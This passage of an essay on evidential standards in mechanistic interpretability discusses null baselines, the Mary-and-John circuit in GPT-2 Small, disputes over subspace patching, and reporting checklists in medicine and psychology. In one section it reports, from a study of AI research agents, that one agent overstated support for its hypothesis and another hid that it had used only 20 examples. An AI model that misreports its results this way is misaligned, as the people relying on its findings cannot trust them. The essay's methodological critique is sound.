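The definition holds given this reply, but readers still have to decide whether an author has excluded the other sources. They can do this for a picture of the weights between curve detectors, because it shows only weights. Those weights are random numbers before training, so readers can imagine the null baseline, which looks like static. DeepDream is a little harder to judge because its pictures also depend on the starting image, but an untrained network is unlikely to fill a cloudy sky with dogs.

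It is hard to judge SAE features by imagination. Few people would have guessed that features from a random transformer could score so well, or that a partly random SAE would have a feature for kindness. The more steps a method has between the network and the picture, the less a reader can tell by looking at the picture. An SAE adds a dataset, a training process and often a language model that writes the descriptions.

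Anthropic also argued from how SAEs are trained. An SAE learns from activations in the middle of a model, without any information about how the later parts use them. So if a feature that responds to Hebrew text also makes Hebrew characters more likely in the output, the later parts of the model must be responsible for that match. This is good evidence that the feature has a real effect, but it can't show that the SAE has found the model's own units, since partly random SAEs also support successful edits.

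Researchers can compare a picture with a null baseline without reducing it to a number. A researcher could mix the picture from her trained network with 19 pictures from scrambled copies of the network and ask a colleague who has never seen it to pick the odd one out. A colleague who guessed would be right only one time in 20. This would test by eye for the signal of structure that Olah and Jermyn describe.

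### What the writing conventions ask for

No convention of circuits-style papers requires a null baseline. Numbered claims make it clear to readers what to test, but authors can support them with any evidence. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and none of them reports the same test on an untrained network. A strength-of-evidence label gives the kind of evidence, but "Medium, Correlational" would be equally correct with or without a baseline. Authors can use a limitations section to disclose that they didn't run a baseline, but they may not think to mention it.

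Margin notes and informal research notes can make a baseline easier to publish. *Towards Monosemanticity* gives its result for the shuffled model in the main text and explains the shuffling in a note. Readers need that note to repeat the test, because the way a network is randomised determines what the baseline tests. A short research note would also suit a baseline that someone else later runs on a published result, since that baseline may be too small for a paper.

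The most useful practice here is publishing the full set of features for readers to browse. Anthropic published the features of both the trained model and the shuffled one, and invited readers to compare them. A reader who doubts Anthropic's judgement can check both sets, which is impossible when a paper shows only its best examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to state which null baselines they used, how uncertain the result is and how far the claim extends. Circuits-style papers could report null baselines by adding a few words to a label they already use, as in "Medium, Correlational, no null baseline". Readers would then know that nobody had yet tried the method on a network with nothing to find.

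## Whether the conventions raised evidential standards

Writing conventions don't make anyone run a null baseline, but they might have raised the field's evidential standard indirectly, by giving critics clearer targets. That argument has four premises:

1. The conventions make claims and doubts explicit.
2. Researchers test explicit claims more often than vague ones.
3. The tests are capable of overturning a claim.
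4. When a test goes against a claim, its authors and the people who cite it change what they assert.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if researchers refute a claim and everyone keeps citing it unchanged, the conventions have only made the paper easier to read.

### Explicit claims with unstated assumptions

Circuits-style papers state many claims and doubts openly. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for each version of their hypothesis, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. But authors rarely explain why an experiment supports the cause they name.

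The invented researcher from earlier deleted her claim about neuron 212 because blanking it did no special harm. Her decision was right only if no other neuron took over its function when it was blanked. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for her result to support a causal conclusion. She could add a strength label, a limitations section and a margin note without mentioning this assumption.

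Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list such assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions that let them infer causes from data. In their view, interpretability researchers tend to report a validation metric instead. For a circuit, this might be the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is running. A high score shows that the circuit can do the task, but the full model might also be using a second circuit.

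An audit published in May 2026 covered ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so partly. The other two, which kept metrics and assumptions apart, were both critiques of existing methods.

The sample included two papers from the *Transformer Circuits Thread*: *Towards Monosemanticity* and its 2024 successor on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both received the worst possible ratings for stating assumptions, testing them and separating them from metrics. Only one other paper, from an ordinary conference, was rated as poorly. Two papers are too few to show that circuits-style papers are worse than others, but these ratings provide no evidence that the conventions make assumptions more explicit.

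Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on identification assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a metric in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

The coders often disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partly disclosing an assumption. They gave the same rating to 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu think this strengthens their case, since readers can't reliably find assumptions that authors leave in loose prose. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear. The limitations sections of circuits-style papers consist largely of the kind of informal remark that the coders disagreed about.

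The audit has serious limits. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. An abstract doesn't show what sections a paper has, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions, and their result adds little to the result for the first ten.

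### A circuit that came with its own doubts

Lin and Liu's main example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The correct completion is "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

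To test the circuit, the researchers measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The average gap was 3.56. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences about other people, 87% of the gap remained.

They knew this wasn't enough. When they disabled all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over. So they added a completeness test. Let F be the average gap, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, removing K should affect M and C about equally, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original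 gap.

Wang and colleagues reported in their introduction that their circuit failed the hardest tests. They also included a paragraph on checks they had skipped for lack of time. Their paper is an ordinary conference paper without evidence labels, so authors can make their doubts explicit without the full set of circuits-style conventions.

Lin and Liu are right that the paper by Wang and colleagues does not list its identification assumptions. But Wang and colleagues did test completeness, one of the assumptions Lin and Liu want authors to state, and published an unfavourable result. The audit still records the paper as having no test that could have counted against its claim.

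### What leads researchers to test a claim

Other researchers have returned to this circuit many times, and clear wording is only one possible reason. GPT-2 Small is free to download and runs on modest hardware, and Wang and colleagues released their code. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing the same task: the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the results can be compared with earlier findings.

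Access to the model matters at least as much as writing conventions for checking claims in circuits-style papers. inneratom-ai could check Goodfire's figures for neurons in 18 days because the models were open. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, even if the company numbers and labels its claims clearly.

A reader also needs working code, as Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a research report, runs the code and checks whether the findings carry over to new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. Half of the agents' pieces were replications of published work, and half were answers to open questions.

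More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the results supported the conclusions. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and one check penalised needlessly repeated code, so these figures don't mean that most of the findings were false.

Some failures were serious, though. One AI agent, asked to study the task with Mary and John, concluded that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents sometimes recall a published conclusion from their training data. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One human-written project included results for experiments whose code was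 missing.

With full access, MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues then tested one version that was given only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement fell to about 45% on average, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing on pass-or-fail checks. The restricted versions mostly erred by failing too many projects.

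This comparison tested AI evaluators, so experienced people might be better at judging a report from its text. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, who also had the code, and only one judge assessed each project. But no reader of the report on correlations, human or AI, could have known about the 20 examples. Putting a label such as "Strong, Causal" next to the figure of 0.66 would only have made the figure look more reliable.

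Running the code also takes time, and the human judges spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found 51 others that the judges had missed. Requiring runnable code would probably get more of a field's claims tested than asking authors to number them.

### A test whose meaning is in dispute

Lin and Liu present a later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), as the test that exposed an unstated assumption behind the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The paper examined subspace patching, a finer version of activation patching. Wang and colleagues had changed the outputs of whole attention heads, while subspace patching changes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If this changes the model's answer as expected, it does not necessarily mean that the model stores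 the relevant information along that direction.

A tiny network shows how this can go wrong. It takes a number x, turns it into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the middle value plus the last one, so the output equals x. Only the last value carries x to the output. The first value has no effect on the output. Changing the middle value would affect the output, but that value is always 0.

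Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first value and the middle one, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses differences in the first value, which the output ignores, to switch on the middle value, which is normally idle. The result can seem to show that the network stores its input along this direction, but it does not.

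Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that represents which name comes first, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Patching along the best direction reduced the gap between the two names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the model, patching reduced the gap by only 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

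They also found a direction that passed the test, in the residual stream at a point where, according to the circuit, the model passes on information about the names' positions. Patching along this direction reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to make the wrong name more likely than the right one. Removing the direction's unreadable part lowered the reduction only to 127.5%.

So the researchers used the circuit to judge which directions were genuine. Their result is a reason for caution about subspace patching. Wang and colleagues had not used that method to find the circuit, so the result does not undermine it. The backup heads are an example of a parallel pathway, which counts against Lin and Liu's complaint that Wang and colleagues never engaged with that possibility.

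Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) contest this warning in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and reject the word "illusion". Geiger helped to develop the method that Makelov and colleagues used to search for directions. The reply's authors argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers can't read, so even a genuine representation may have an unreadable part. Their example is the last hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. If they remove the unreadable part of that direction, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5.

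This example is weaker than it looks, because removing part of the direction also shortens it. Restoring its original length makes the patch produce 5 again, but the false direction then passes the test too, so the tiny network can't settle the argument.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an effect in GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that because several components share the task, one that closes nearly half the gap is important even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

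Some tests in the field have given clearer results. Minder and colleagues showed that most of the features in their crosscoder that seemed exclusive to a chat model were not, and Anthropic's ghost grads stopped helping once the team had fixed other problems. In those cases, people could agree on what would count as failure. Numbering a claim doesn't create that agreement unless its authors also state which result would count against it.

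### What people assert after a test

Authors have sometimes responded well when a test went against them. Smith and colleagues moved their team away from SAEs, and Cammarata publicly took back part of *Zoom In*, though only after six years. Anthropic added a correction above its advice on ghost grads but not above its crosscoder note.

People who cite a paper describe its claims less carefully than the paper itself does. Yin and Steinhardt describe the original claim about induction heads more strongly in some sentences than in others. The background section of *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes Wang and colleagues' circuit as name movers that get the right answer and other heads that suppress the wrong one, but omits the backup heads and the failed completeness test. Lin and Liu, who ask other researchers for more careful disclosure, say the circuit has 10 heads, when it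 has 26.

Their audit contains one hopeful sign. Under the stricter way of resolving disagreements, only two of seven papers on activation patching substituted a metric for an assumption, compared with all six papers on SAEs. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches had made researchers in that area more careful. The numbers are small and come from abstracts, but a rising evidential standard would produce this kind of change. If their explanation is right, the improvement came from critical experiments such as those of Makelov and colleagues.

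There is little sign that the field as a whole requires a higher standard of evidence. Lan and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still citing recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. Such calls may begin to raise the standard, but researchers wouldn't need to make them if the field already required claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

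### Reporting rules in other fields

Other fields have measured the effects of journals' reporting guidelines. In medicine, the CONSORT checklist sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

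One of the five concerned how researchers kept the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe this adequately, and their overall scores for completeness were 0.68 standard deviations higher. But none of the evaluations was randomised, so the endorsing journals may have differed in other ways. The reviewers also couldn't tell how many of these journals checked that authors had followed the list.

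Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested the ARRIVE checklist for animal research in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. One group went through the usual process, while authors in the other also had to fill in the checklist, giving the page on which they addressed each item.

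No paper in either group met all the requirements. Only one of the 38 items improved. The share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could fill one in without changing their paper.

New instructions to authors can have just as little effect. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* revised its instructions in 2016 and 2018. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness*, an audit of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, found that several bad practices were at least as common as before.

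Nature's journals were stricter and, from May 2013, required authors to complete a checklist when revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 223 earlier articles with 225 later ones and with similar articles in other journals. Summarizing research on the policy, Hair and colleagues write that reporting improved significantly more in Nature's journals than in the others.

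Psychology allows a more direct comparison, because it has both a voluntary and an enforced version of preregistration. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and analysis plan online before they collect data. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan first, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

Ordinary preregistration seems to have had limited effects. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not report fewer positive results, although the team had expected them to because preregistration leaves researchers less freedom to adjust their analysis. They did tend to have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of how many participants they needed.

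Van den Akker and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of papers without preregistration. *Registered reports*, a study of early examples from parapsychology, found that 11 of 131 statistical tests (8.4%) were significant in registered reports, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% should be significant by chance, and the registered reports were much closer to that rate.

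Researchers weren't randomly assigned to write registered reports, and they may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Registered reports don't seem to be lower in quality, though. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. The raters judged the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel.

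The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. Without a comparison like those in psychology, it's hard to say how much difference this makes.

The conventions of circuits-style papers most resemble the ARRIVE request and ordinary preregistration, because authors can follow them badly or not at all and still publish. Experience in other fields suggests that such requests may improve some details of reporting but seldom change which results people publish. Most of the medical studies also measured only whether papers contained certain information, which is closer to readability than to an evidential standard.

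### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared interpretability papers that follow these conventions with similar papers that don't. Lin and Liu's audit comes closest, but they chose their papers to represent different methods, not different writing styles.

Judging what the conventions caused therefore depends on individual cases, which are hard to interpret. Researchers test Anthropic's claims partly because the company is famous and its papers are widely read in the field. The conventions also spread together with other habits, such as releasing code and arguing about results on public forums. A correction to a numbered claim might have come just as quickly without the number. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described in an ordinary conference paper also attracted plenty of scrutiny.

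The conventions sometimes helped critics. The label "Plausibility" marked a gap in the evidence on induction heads that Crosbie and Shutova later filled. But the assumptions that caused the most trouble were usually unlabelled, such as the assumption that a crosscoder vector of length zero indicates a missing concept.

A better study would pair circuits-style papers with conference papers on the same topic from the same year. Coders would list each paper's main claims, then count those that outsiders tested and those that the authors narrowed or withdrew within three years of publication. Differences in fame and in access to the models would still confound the comparison.

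An experiment could test the conventions' effects by giving researchers the same unpublished result, half of them with numbered claims and evidence labels and half without. A week later, each would write down what the paper claimed and which experiment they would run next. The summaries would measure readability. The choice of experiment would show whether the conventions direct people to the weakest part of the evidence, although only a follow-up could show whether anyone then ran the test.
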